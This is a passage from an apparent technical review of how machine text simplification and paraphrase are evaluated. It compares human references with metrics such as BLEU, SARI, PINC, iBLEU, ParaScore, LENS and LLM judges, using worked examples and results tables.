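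A deletion can also make a text harder to read. ChatGPT shortened "The International Court of Justice (ICJ)" to "The ICJ", which leaves some readers with an abbreviation they don't know. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, unexplained abbreviations, technical terms and strings of nouns were among the things that readers from other fields most often marked as difficult.

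### Factual errors in human references

Devaraj and colleagues studied human simplifications from the simplest level of Newsela and from WikiLarge, a collection of roughly matched sentences from ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia. Three crowd workers who had passed a test compared each simplification with its source. They checked separately for inserted, deleted and substituted information, and judged whether any change preserved the main idea. The table gives the results for the two test sets. The rows don't quite add up to 100% because workers marked a few pairs as gibberish.

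| Type of change | Collection | None or trivial | Main idea kept | Main idea lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Newsela | 15.8% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Deletion | WikiLarge | 76.2% | 18.0% | 3.5% |
| Insertion | Newsela | 68.2% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| Insertion | WikiLarge | 91.1% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Substitution | Newsela | 94.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Substitution | WikiLarge | 90.1% | 6.7% | 0.9% |

Devaraj and colleagues call all these changes "errors" for short, but say that some may be acceptable in a simplification. Newsela's professional editors rewrote whole articles and could move information to a neighbouring sentence, where a worker looking at a single pair wouldn't see it. The 42.9% for Newsela therefore doesn't mean that the editors lost the main idea almost half the time. In one pair, the source quotes a creative director on the hidden cost of making sausages and mentions in passing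 that the director's company has projects in Asia. The simplification reads only "The company is working on several projects in China and Asia." The quotation may well appear elsewhere in the simplified article.

Such a sentence can be good in its article and still be a poor reference. If a system is given only the sausage sentence and keeps the quotation, it has preserved the main idea, but its output will share few words with the human version.

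Other errors don't depend on the surrounding article. A licence in WikiLarge lets the reader add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The human simplification omits those four words, so it appears to allow changes to the original document, which the licence implicitly forbids.

Explanations can also introduce false information. One Newsela source calls Mutanabbi Street a hotbed of dissent, and the editor changed this to "a place where protest marches are held". The new phrase is easier to picture, but people can dissent without marching, and the source sentence doesn't mention marches. Like the editor who defined an artery, this editor was trying to help, but added a claim that needs its own evidence.

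Substitutions that lost the main idea were rare in the human text, at under 1% in both collections. Some of the older systems that Devaraj and colleagues tested did much worse. ACCESS, whose controls for length and vocabulary MUSS later reused, made non-trivial substitutions in 26.8% of its WikiLarge outputs, compared with 7.6% of the human simplifications. T5 made them in only 1.6%, probably because it changed so little. In the later SALSA comparison, the two T5 models edited less than any other system.

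## What people keep and change when they paraphrase

A person who paraphrases a text has to keep and reword the difficult details that someone simplifying it could leave out. The strict definition of paraphrase requires each text to entail the other, while the looser one requires only approximately the same meaning.

### Strict and loose paraphrases

*A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes one paraphrase that meets the strict definition and one that does not. "This did not bother anybody" and "Nobody was bothered by this" entail each other, so changing between active and passive can be harmless. Turning a passive into an active is riskier, because the active verb needs a subject. One source sentence begins "According to the police, it appears the fire was monitored for a long time", which a paraphrasing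 program changed to "The police seem to have been watching the fire for a long time". In the source, the police report that somebody watched the fire, but that may not have been the police. Neither sentence entails the other, and the mistake is serious enough to fail the looser definition too.

Entailment depends only on when a sentence is true, so a change of register does not affect it. A program turned "However, the operation took some time" into "But the surgery took a while". The strict definition permits the less formal "But" and "a while", even in a document where they would sound wrong. Changing "operation" to "surgery" is the problem, because the operation could have been a military one.

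Human paraphrases often lose a little nuance. One writer changed Lindsay Lohan's "very strange actions" to "strange actions". The original entails the paraphrase but not the reverse, since strange actions need not be very strange. Most readers would still accept this as a paraphrase.

Questions need a different test because they are neither true nor false. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017) counts two questions as paraphrases if they would produce equivalent database queries, because its questions were meant for training systems that turn language into such queries. It rejects "Are there professors other than Stout who teach Algorithms?" as a paraphrase of "Is Professor Stout the only person who teaches Algorithms?" A student would learn the same thing from either question, but the yes and no answers are reversed.

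Linguists also classify paraphrases by what the writer changed. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) uses a typology with 25 types of change that preserve the meaning and 13 that do not. It groups changes by what triggers them, so replacing "failed" with "failure" is a word-level change even though it forces changes in the rest of the sentence. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) revises the typology to 24 types. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts its types into four broad groups, which the table below applies to the London sentence.

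| Group | What the writer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The choice, form or spelling of a word | "chiefly" becomes "mainly" |
| Structure | Punctuation or the way clauses are joined | "devoting himself" becomes "where he devoted himself" |
| Meaning | Which words carry the content | "devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" becomes "practical teaching took up most of his time" |
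| Other | Word order, or adding and deleting words | "practical teaching" becomes "teaching" |

The last example loses information, so a typology that counts deletion as a type of paraphrase is describing the looser kind.

### How the task affects the wording

People who can see the source tend to reuse its words. To avoid this, Chen and Dolan (2011), in *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation*, had Mechanical Turk workers describe short video clips in one sentence each. Different workers described the same event without seeing each other's sentences. For comparison, Chen and Dolan also showed workers a thousand of these sentences and collected two direct paraphrases of each.

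They measured the difference in wording with a score called PINC (Paraphrase In N-gram Changes). An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. PINC takes the share of the rewrite's n-grams that do not occur in the source, and averages this share over runs of one to four words:

PINC = average for n = 1 to 4 of [1 − (n-grams shared with the source) / (n-grams in the rewrite)].

The score, multiplied by 100, ranges from 0 for a copy to 100 for a rewrite that shares no words with the source. Direct paraphrases averaged 70.08, and independent descriptions of the same clip averaged 78.75.

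Both averages make the rewriting look more extensive than it is. The TurkCorpus version of the London sentence changes only two words in ten but has a PINC of about 53, because each new word also creates several new two-, three- and four-word runs.

The video descriptions vary more, partly because the workers did not always agree on what they saw. For one clip, some wrote that a woman was coating meat in breadcrumbs, while others mentioned a man or flour instead. These sentences are useful as loose paraphrases, but they do not entail one another.

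Jiang and colleagues kept the source visible and varied the task. In each of 13 conditions, workers wrote ten paraphrases for each of 20 sentences, 2,600 in all. Two of the researchers judged whether each paraphrase had the same meaning as the source. In the baseline condition, the sources were questions about university courses, and the instructions included two examples that changed both words and structure. Workers in this condition earned a bonus for matching another worker's paraphrase. The table gives results for the baseline and six variations, with PINC calculated only for correct paraphrases.

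| Condition | Same meaning | PINC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74% | 68 |
| Examples that change words only | 90% | 55 |
| One example that changes words, one that changes structure | 89% | 58 |
| No examples | 84% | 63 |
| Bonus for a paraphrase that nobody else wrote | 72% | 69 |
| Another worker's paraphrase as the source | 68% | 74 |
| Newspaper sentences | 68% | 38 |

For the questions about courses, the conditions with the most varied wording had the most errors. The examples had a large effect, while the bonus for originality had no significant effect. Workers who saw someone else's paraphrase moved further from the original sentence, and any error in that paraphrase could carry over into theirs. The newspaper sentences, which were much longer, scored low on both measures, and workers often rearranged parts of a sentence without changing the wording.

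This trade-off between changed wording and kept meaning depends partly on who writes the paraphrases. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 7% of the workers wrote a quarter of the incorrect paraphrases, and the best 30% made no mistakes. Careful writers with enough time can change much of the wording and still keep most of the meaning. Bawden and colleagues had two native English speakers write five paraphrases for each of 500 sentences, making them as different as possible from the source and from one another. On a sample of 100 sentences, raters gave these paraphrases 95.2 out of 100 for preserving the meaning. The most faithful of four programs scored 91.7, and the one with the most varied output scored 85.0. The human paraphrases also differed more from one another, scoring 0.80 on a measure of vocabulary differences, compared with 0.40 for the most varied program's.

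### Paraphrased references in translation evaluation

Researchers usually score a translation system by comparing its output with a human translation, called a reference. Human translators often follow the word order and phrasing of the original, a style known as translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that references in this style favour systems that translate in the same way. They hired linguists to paraphrase the German references for 1,997 English news sentences from the 2019 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition.

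They first tried this on 100 sentences. The linguists made only minor changes, which had little effect on the scores. Freitag and colleagues then asked them to change as much as they could without changing the meaning, and gave them four steps:

1. Read the sentence several times until its meaning is clear.
2. Note the main ideas.
3. Write a new version without looking at the original.
4. Compare the two and rework any phrases that are still too similar.

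They also suggested starting the sentence at a different point, using as many synonyms as possible and changing the structure. The third step, like the videos, probably helps because writers who cannot see the source are less likely to reuse its words.

One source was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard German translation also mentions the bells before the churches. Two paraphrases start with the churches' problems and make them the cause of the silence. One of these says that the churches are struggling, and so the bells no longer ring.

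Raters scored each German text from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the English source. The standard reference averaged 85.3 and its paraphrase 81.8. But BLEU scores agreed more closely with the human ranking of 22 translation systems when the paraphrase was the reference, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.72 to 0.79. Paraphrasing a second professional translation raised tau only from 0.76 to 0.77.

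Twenty-two systems form 231 pairs, so a rise of 0.07 means BLEU ordered about eight more pairs correctly. The improvement was clearest among the best systems. Of the seven that people rated highest, the one they ranked fourth got the top BLEU score with the standard reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU put these seven in the same order as people did, except for two ties. On the previous year's test, paraphrasing raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91. It made no difference to TER, a measure based on the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference.

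A less accurate text can be the better reference because evaluators use it to compare systems. If a paraphrase loses some nuance, every system loses some matches, and the ranking may hardly change. A reference in translationese does change the ranking, because it gives extra matches to systems that translate word for word. In the winning system's output, the most common four-token match with the standard reference was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. Matches with the paraphrase were rarer and had more content, such as the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

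Freitag and colleagues tested this explanation on three more systems. Raters gave 84.5 to a system trained only on translated sentence pairs, and 86.1 and 87.8 to two systems designed to produce more natural German. With the standard reference, the lowest-rated system had the highest BLEU score, 39.4, against 34.6 and 37.9 for the other two. With the paraphrased reference, the BLEU scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, the same order as the raters' scores, though by small margins.

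More accurate references did not produce better BLEU rankings. For each sentence, the researchers picked the highest-rated of the two translations and two paraphrases. This raised the average rating to 95.3, but tau was still 0.79. The ratings may slightly understate the quality of the paraphrases, because a translation that follows the order of the source is easier to check.

References can also affect how developers build a system. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) made two versions of an English-to-German system. They used standard references to choose the settings of the first and paraphrased references to choose the settings of the second. On standard references, the second version scored 39.8 BLEU, 5.2 points lower than the first, and a developer would normally have discarded it. But professional linguists rated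 the second version 4.72 and the first 4.27, on a scale where 6 is perfect. They found the second version's output more fluent in 63.8% of comparisons and the first's in 27.2%.

The version tuned on standard references translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" literally, as "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest". The other version produced the German for "Tomorrow everything is different". Its freer translations were sometimes wrong. In a sentence about support for "such a run", it used "Ansturm" (a rush or onslaught) instead of the correct, more literal "Lauf".

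Adding paraphrases to a standard reference helps less reliably than replacing it. When Bawden and colleagues added their five human paraphrases to the original references for 500 German-to-English sentences, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings of whole systems rose from 0.895 to 0.948. Five paraphrases from the program with the most varied output raised it to 0.939. However, added references can match phrases in bad translations as well as good ones. For single sentences, the human paraphrases corrected BLEU's ranking of two translations in 8.30% of comparisons but made a correct ranking wrong in 6.46%.

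The original reference also stays in the set, so a system can still get credit for the matches that Freitag and colleagues wanted to remove. They found the same thing with their own texts, where BLEU with all four references together had a tau of 0.75, lower than with the first paraphrase alone.

### Measures that penalise copying

BLEU rewards copying in paraphrasing, as it does in simplification. Chen and Dolan pointed out that, judged by BLEU alone, the best paraphraser would be one that changes nothing. Measures of word overlap can also miss good paraphrases. *Neural Paraphrase Generation with Stacked Residual LSTM Networks* (2016) notes that they give no credit for replacing "London" with "Capital of UK".

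PINC scores rise with that change, but an unrelated sentence would also score 100. Chen and Dolan therefore used PINC together with BLEU, computed against a large set of references, to check the meaning. PINC correlated well (0.67) with raters' judgments of how much the wording differed. Its correlation with overall quality was only 0.08, but rose to 0.44 among paraphrases with BLEU scores above 90, because new wording improves a paraphrase only if the meaning is preserved.

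Human sentences scored higher than program output on PINC but lower on BLEU. Chen and Dolan scored each video description as a paraphrase of the others, and the averages were 77.2 for PINC and 52.9 for BLEU. Their four programs scored about 45 to 48 for PINC and about 69 to 70 for BLEU. The references included the source, so a program that changed little had an advantage on BLEU. Using BLEU alone would have ranked these early programs well ahead of people.

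Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, introduced iBLEU, which subtracts a penalty for similarity to the source:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, references) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, source).

*Action Controlled Paraphrasing* (2024) uses iBLEU as its main measure because copying the source scores well on BLEU. The weight α determines how much iBLEU penalizes copying. *Vector-Quantized Prompt Learning for Paraphrase Generation* (2023) sets α to 0.8, which may be too lenient.

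*SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) compared copying with two OpenAI models on three datasets, one of which consists of pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning. The table shows the results for the Quora set, with iBLEU scores calculated from the first two columns using an α of 0.8. The iBLEU scores are approximate because the overlap with the source covers all five paraphrases that a model wrote for each question, while the other columns cover only the best one.

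| Output | BLEU | Overlap with source | iBLEU | BERT-iBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 36.5 | 100 | 9.2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 36.4 | −1.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 32.1 | 0.1 | 86.2 |

Copying still has the highest iBLEU, and GPT-4o-mini overtakes it only when α is below about 0.7. BERT-iBLEU avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of similarity in meaning and difference in wording, which is zero if either part is zero. A program that copies its input therefore scores zero, even though it preserves the meaning perfectly.

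Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, found that quality ratings rose with distance from the source only up to a point. They measured distance by counting the edits between two texts, on a scale where 0 is a copy. In one example, the source calls natural language processing (NLP) "a potential research field". Changing "potential" to "promising" gave a distance of 0.21 and a rating of 0.4 out of 1. Raters gave full marks to both "NLP is a promising study area", at a distance of 0.53, and "The NLP field has high potential", at 0.79.

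Their measure, ParaScore, has the form

ParaScore = max(similarity to source, similarity to reference) + ω × difference score.

It measures similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context, so a synonym can count as a match. The weight ω sets how much the difference score counts. The difference score is −1 for a copy, rises steadily to 0.35 at a distance of 0.35, and stays at 0.35 for larger distances. In the example above, the first rewrite gets about −0.19 and the other two get 0.35 each.

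Shen and colleagues tested the measures against human ratings of paraphrased tweets. The correlation with the ratings was −0.12 for BLEU, 0.01 for iBLEU, 0.49 for BERTScore computed against the source, and 0.52 for ParaScore. When they added unchanged sources and rated each one zero, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.32, while ParaScore's barely changed, at 0.53. Because the researchers assigned the zeros themselves, this second test mainly confirms that ParaScore penalises copying as they intended.

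Without the human reference, ParaScore reached 0.49 on the original tweets. The reference therefore added only 0.03 there, but 0.09 on a Chinese dataset. This is partly because most paraphrases in both sets were closer in wording to the source than to the reference.

The ParaScore of a human paraphrase varies with the instructions the writer was given, because they affect the difference score. The TurkCorpus version of the London sentence would lose points for changing too little, as would many of the cautious rewrites in Freitag and colleagues' first trial. A paraphrase written to be as different as possible would usually pass the threshold, beyond which further changes earn no more points.

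The 2025 results suggest that models can reword about as much as people do, but this depends on how the human sentences were produced. In Perełkiewicz and colleagues' Quora data, the BLEU score for copying also measures how much the human questions overlap with their sources. It is 36.5, close to the overlap for the two models. In another of their datasets, made up of captions that different people wrote for the same photograph, the human overlap is 22.2 and GPT-4o-mini's is 50.4. The caption writers saw only the picture, while the model was given a sentence to reword. The human and model figures are calculated slightly differently, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference.

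The third dataset is news text with references written by ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini's BLEU score is 47.6 on this dataset, compared with 8.2 on the Quora questions and 9.8 on the captions. The score may be higher partly because the texts are longer, since copying the input also scores higher here, but the references are probably also phrased more like GPT-4o-mini's output.

Newer models may also differ from people in their vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared texts by four ChatGPT models with texts by 240 people. All four models differed from people on each of six measures of vocabulary, and the two newest, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. The texts were original writing, so the study does not show how these models paraphrase. But if a model also uses more varied words when it paraphrases, it could score higher than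 people on PINC without writing better paraphrases.

Some studies also give the model several attempts. Perełkiewicz and colleagues had each model write five paraphrases and kept the one that scored best on a metric closely related to BERT-iBLEU. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) likewise selects outputs that are close to the source in meaning and far from it in wording. A person who submits a single paraphrase doesn't have this advantage. For a fair comparison, the model should get only one attempt, or people should also write several versions, with the best one selected in the same way.

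## Scoring machine output by its similarity to human rewrites

An automatic score for simplifications has to account for deletion as well as rewording. A human reference helps because it shows which details at least one writer thought could be cut.

### BLEU, BERTScore and SARI

For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of an output's word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in a reference. It combines the four shares and lowers the score of outputs that are too short, since a system could otherwise score well by writing only a few safe words. BLEU doesn't compare the output with the source, so it can't distinguish words the system introduced from words it left in place.

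BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of counting exact matches. *SiTSE* (2024), a study of simplification in Sinhala, describes it as comparing words through contextual embeddings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. The metric pairs each word of the output with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities, so "taught" can earn some credit when the reference has "teacher".

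SARI, which the 2016 TurkCorpus paper introduced, also uses the source. It checks whether the system added, kept and deleted the same n-grams as the human writers. Precision is the share of the system's choices that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's choices that the system also made. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The overall score is

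SARI = (F1 for added n-grams + F1 for kept n-grams + precision for deleted n-grams) / 3,

with each part averaged over runs of one to four words. Deletion has no recall term because, according to *SiTSE*, deleting too much harms readability far more than deleting too little.

### SARI on the London sentence

The calculation is easy to follow if it uses only single words, counts each word once and ignores punctuation. The source is "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching", and the reference is the ASSET rewrite, "He lived in London. He was a teacher." The reference keeps three of the source's ten words ("he", "in" and "London"), drops the other seven and adds four.

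The copy baseline keeps all ten words, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/10 and its recall is 3/3, so its F1 for kept words is 0.46. It scores zero for added and deleted words because it adds and deletes nothing, so its overall score is 0.46/3, or about 0.15.

Another output, "He moved to London and mainly taught", keeps "he", "to" and "London" from the source. The reference keeps three source words, including two of these, so precision, recall and F1 for kept words are all 0.67. The output drops seven words, six of which the reference also drops, so it scores 0.86 for deletions. None of its four new words are in the reference, so it scores zero for additions. The average of the three scores is about 0.51.

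The output deserves more than zero, because "taught" is as easy to read as "was a teacher", and "mainly" preserves a detail that the ASSET writer left out. The table adds three more outputs, scored in the same way.

| Output | Keep | Add | Delete | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| He settled in London. He devoted himself chiefly to practical teaching. (HSplit) | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
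| He moved to London and mainly taught. | 0.67 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to | 0.55 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| He settled in London and devoted himself to teaching. (MUSS) | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The last four scores are almost the same, although one of the texts is a broken sentence. The broken sentence scores slightly higher than the fair simplification because both words it cuts are also missing from the reference. Comparing word pairs instead of single words widens the gap to 0.42 for the broken sentence against 0.30 for the fair simplification.

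The HSplit rewrite scores more than three times as high as the copy, mostly because it changes "devoting" to "devoted". This counts as one deletion, which happens to be correct, so the rewrite gets full marks for deleting. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) warns of a related distortion in SARI, which has five component measures (precision and recall for adding and keeping, and precision for deleting). A system that only splits sentences is likely to score high on three of them, whatever the quality of its splits.

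Cutting off the end of a sentence also earns high SARI scores on real datasets. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) includes a baseline that removes the last 20% of the words, and reports that it scores well because it balances keeping and deleting. A SARI score no higher than this baseline's is therefore not evidence that a system can simplify text.

The separate parts of SARI are therefore more informative than the total. *GRS* (2022) reports them for Newsela, on a scale of 0 to 100. Copying the source scores 12.24 overall and 36.72 for kept words. Two earlier systems score 37.20 and 38.36 overall, but they score slightly lower than copying for kept words and only 1.51 and 1.01 for added words. Almost all of their lead comes from deletion, where they score 73.53 and 77.58. Their outputs are about half as long as the sources. Newsela's editors also delete a lot, so heavy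 deletion may be the right strategy for that dataset, but a total of 38 is very little evidence of whether a system can find an easier word.

More references can raise the score for added words, because an added word counts as correct if any reference contains it. Adding the TurkCorpus rewrite of the London sentence to the ASSET one makes "mainly" a match and raises the score from 0 to 0.20, though "taught" still doesn't count because neither reference contains it.

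Scores also depend on the software. *EASSE* (2019) introduced a package to standardise these calculations, but different versions of SARI are still in use. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the version in the Hugging Face library gives significantly different scores from the original for some passages. The track's organisers used the original because they knew of no evidence that the newer version agrees with human judgments. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore come from the software rather than the systems.

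SARI is still a standard choice. *SimpCue* (2026), a study of prompting for simplification in several languages, uses it as the primary score and also reports BLEU, BERTScore and a measure based on matching characters.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

LENS, the metric that Maddela and colleagues developed, learns from human ratings how to score a simplification. Their training data consists of about 2,400 simplifications of 100 sentences, each with five ratings. A language model converts the source, the output and one reference into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses the products and differences of these lists to predict the rating. LENS repeats this for each reference and takes the highest prediction:

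LENS = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ),

where zᵢ is the predicted rating using reference i. Taking the maximum means that an output only has to do well against one reference. An output that splits a sentence shouldn't lose points because nine other writers chose to shorten it. Training follows the same idea, and the version that did best overall learned only from the three references that gave each output its highest predictions.

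Maddela and colleagues tested the metrics on deliberately bad outputs. For each recent Wikipedia sentence, they scored a held-out human rewrite, an unchanged copy of the source and three damaged versions. The damaged versions had 10% of the words missing, 5% of the words scrambled, or a full stop inserted in the middle. BERTScore gave some of these texts a higher average than the human rewrites. SARI scored the unchanged copies low but the damaged versions higher, much as in the London example. LENS ranked the human rewrites first, the copies second and the damaged versions last.

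The table shows how well the metrics agree with human raters. The first column of numbers gives Kendall's tau on SimpEval 2022, the set of 60 recent sentences. It counts only pairs of outputs that were more than five points apart and that all raters put in the same order. The second column converts tau into the share of pairs ordered correctly. The last column gives the correlation with simplicity ratings for outputs from six older systems.

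| Metric | Tau, SimpEval 2022 | Pairs in the right order | Simplicity, older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.033 | 48% | 0.438 |
| BERTScore | 0.112 | 56% | 0.614 |
| SARI | 0.149 | 57% | 0.366 |
| LENS | 0.331 | 67% | 0.749 |

LENS is clearly the best of these metrics, but it still gets a third of the pairs wrong, even though these are the easy ones. The older outputs vary much more in quality, which probably explains why every metric looks better on them. BERTScore beats SARI on the older outputs but not on SimpEval 2022, so a metric's record on old systems is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

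Using a metric to choose between outputs is a more demanding test, because any flaw in the metric affects which text people read. Maddela and colleagues had a small T5 model write a pool of candidates for each sentence. They scored each candidate against the others as references and selected the one with the highest average score. Raters gave the model's ordinary output 68.71 out of 100. Selecting with LENS raised this to 72.80, while selecting with SARI lowered it to 64.31, even though the SARI score rose from 47.5 to 49.6. The size of the pool may explain part of the fall, since a wider search tends to turn up worse candidates from this kind of model.

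LENS also gives inflated scores to systems that use it to choose their output. A much larger T5 model that did this scored 74.4 on LENS, just above GPT-4 at 73.5, but raters gave GPT-4 93.63 and the T5 model 90.13. SARI also ranked the T5 model above GPT-4.

Some systems still choose their output with rules based on SARI. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a competition entry that generates several simplifications with a language model and picks one using a rule that approximates SARI's keep and delete scores without references. The rule omits the score for added words, which is the hardest part to imitate without a human text.

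Both human references and human ratings are scarce outside English. *DETECT* adapts the LENS design to German. It still compares outputs with human references, but it learns from scores given by three small language models instead of human raters. These LLM judges scored simplicity, meaning preservation and fluency separately. If any of the three scores was below 25, the lowest became the total. Otherwise,

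total = 0.4 × meaning + 0.4 × simplicity + 0.2 × fluency.

This rule prevents a fluent, simple sentence from getting a good total if its meaning is wrong. On 360 test outputs, DETECT's total correlated at 0.64 with the expert raters' total, compared with 0.55 for BERTScore, 0.32 for BLEU and 0.14 for SARI. Most of DETECT's advantage comes from meaning preservation. On simplicity, its correlation was 0.32, lower than BERTScore's 0.42.

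The LLM judges may be responsible for that weakness. Their scores for simplicity and meaning correlated at 0.82, while the human raters' scores correlated at only 0.25. The judges' scores for each text seem to reflect a single general impression. DETECT also gave fairly high scores to many outputs that people had rated very low, so a high score does not reliably show that a text is safe to publish.

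### Telling good outputs apart

In *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification*, Wu and Arase (2024) tested whether the metrics can identify bad outputs from a strong model. They compared GPT-4 with Control-T5, an older system trained specifically to simplify. Three annotators rated each output for fluency, meaning and simplicity on a scale of 1 to 3. An output counted as high quality if at least two annotators gave it a 3 on all three criteria.

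For Control-T5, the correlation with these labels was 0.68 for BERTScore and 0.38 for LENS. For GPT-4, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.08. Correlations are lower when nearly all outputs are good, because there are few bad ones to detect, but this can't fully explain the gap. When Wu and Arase balanced the numbers of good and bad GPT-4 outputs, the correlations rose only to 0.20 for BERTScore and 0.11 for LENS.

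BERTScore's high correlation for Control-T5 depended largely on Newsela, and fell to 0.36 without it. Most of Control-T5's bad outputs came from Newsela, where it often deleted long parts of a sentence and left the rest alone. BERTScore detected these deletions well, but a simple word count would also detect them.

Wu and Arase also had annotators mark specific errors in 1,800 outputs, and none of the metrics could distinguish the outputs with errors from those without. A typical GPT-4 error was to replace easy words with harder ones. For example, GPT-4 changed "the only female entertainer allowed to perform" to "the sole woman performer permitted". A metric that measures similarity in meaning is unlikely to penalize "sole" or "permitted", since both mean much the same as the words they replace.

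SARI did better at comparing whole systems. GPT-4 had higher SARI scores than Control-T5 on ASSET (47.3 to 44.9) and Newsela (41.4 to 38.6), in agreement with the human ratings, while BLEU scores were much higher for Control-T5 on both. But Wu and Arase had picked GPT-4's prompts by their SARI scores, and the gap between the best and worst prompts was 4.5 points on ASSET and 3.6 on Newsela. Both gaps are larger than GPT-4's lead, so it might well have come second with a poor prompt.

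More recent methods have improved on this only slightly. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 48 existing metrics on the SimpEval data, and the one they selected reached a tau of 0.246. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, reached 0.272 and 0.294 when given the human raters' instructions. A weighted combination of existing metrics and new LLM judges, fitted to a small number of human ratings, reached about 0.32. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.331 for LENS, because that figure covers only the clearer pairs.

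Both judges were small models even by 2025 standards, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. However, the raters agreed only weakly with one another on SimpEval 2022, which limits how closely any metric can match them.

### Scoring without a human text

Reference-free metrics use only the source and the output, or the output alone, so they can score texts that nobody has simplified by hand. These include most of the texts that people want simplified. LENS-SALSA is a version of LENS trained on the edit annotations that Heineman and colleagues collected. REFEREE is trained first on existing metrics and then on human ratings. SLE estimates only how simple a sentence is.

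In *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation*, Maddela and Alva-Manchego (2025) tested these metrics on longer texts. They took 60 ChatGPT simplifications of news texts and damaged each one in several ways. The table shows how often each metric scored the damaged version lower than the original simplification. For the last column, they replaced the simplification with the source text, lightly rewording a tenth of its sentences. Random guessing would be right half the time.

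| Metric | Uses a reference | Longest 20% of sentences removed | Two sentences from the same article added | Source almost unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | Yes | 88% | 45% | 43% |
| BERTScore | Yes | 83% | 97% | 16% |
| LENS | Yes | 60% | 53% | 83% |
| LENS-SALSA | No | 65% | 52% | 90% |
| REFEREE | No | 11% | 98% | 92% |
| SLE | No | 43% | 87% | 27% |
| Llama 3 as judge | No | 83% | 97% | 80% |

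The most consistent metric is the LLM judge, a small Llama 3 model that was given no human reference. A metric can therefore detect gross damage without one. REFEREE nearly always gave a higher score to the version with its longest sentences missing, so a developer who relied on it could build a system that cuts far too much.

Detecting planted errors is easier than ranking real outputs. On 120 pairs of simplified medical abstracts, the Llama 3 judge correlated only weakly with human judgments of readability (tau = 0.117). LENS reached 0.383, REFEREE 0.316 and LENS-SALSA 0.200. SARI, at −0.083, did slightly worse than chance.

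LENS improved further, to 0.433 (about 72% of pairs in the right order), when Maddela and Alva-Manchego divided the abstracts into smaller units. Their method links sentences in the source to similar sentences in the output and the reference, scores each linked group separately, and averages the results. It also raised REFEREE's success rate on missing sentences from 11% to 76%. But it made most metrics worse at detecting added material, because it scores an invented sentence as one unit among many.

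References matter most for judging deletions. Maddela and Alva-Manchego found that reference-free metrics better predicted ratings of meaning preservation when the raters penalised deletion heavily. Metrics with references had a small advantage on a dataset that tested whether readers could still answer questions about the text. A metric that compares the output only with the source can detect a missing sentence, but it can't show whether a human writer would have cut it too.

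Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024), in *Evaluating Document Simplification*, argue that simplicity and meaning preservation need separate scores, because improving one often worsens the other and a combined score doesn't show the balance between them. To measure meaning preservation, they used two metrics from summarisation research. SummaC estimates whether the source entails each sentence of the output. QAFactEval generates questions from the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers.

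Both metrics can give a high score to a very short output, because a single accurate sentence doesn't contradict the source. Cripwell and colleagues therefore ran them in reverse as well, to check how much of the source the output still covers. The reversed scores detect excessive cutting but penalize every omission. Newsela's versions for younger readers, which editors cut heavily, would presumably score poorly.

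For simplicity, Cripwell and colleagues compared each document's predicted reading level with the level that the system was aiming for:

error = average of |predicted level − target level|.

The predicted level is the average of SLE's estimates for the document's sentences. Unlike a readability formula, this measure doesn't always reward simpler text. A text for twelve-year-olds scores worse if it reads like one for eight-year-olds. The target level partly replaces a reference because it specifies the intended readers, but it doesn't indicate which facts they need.

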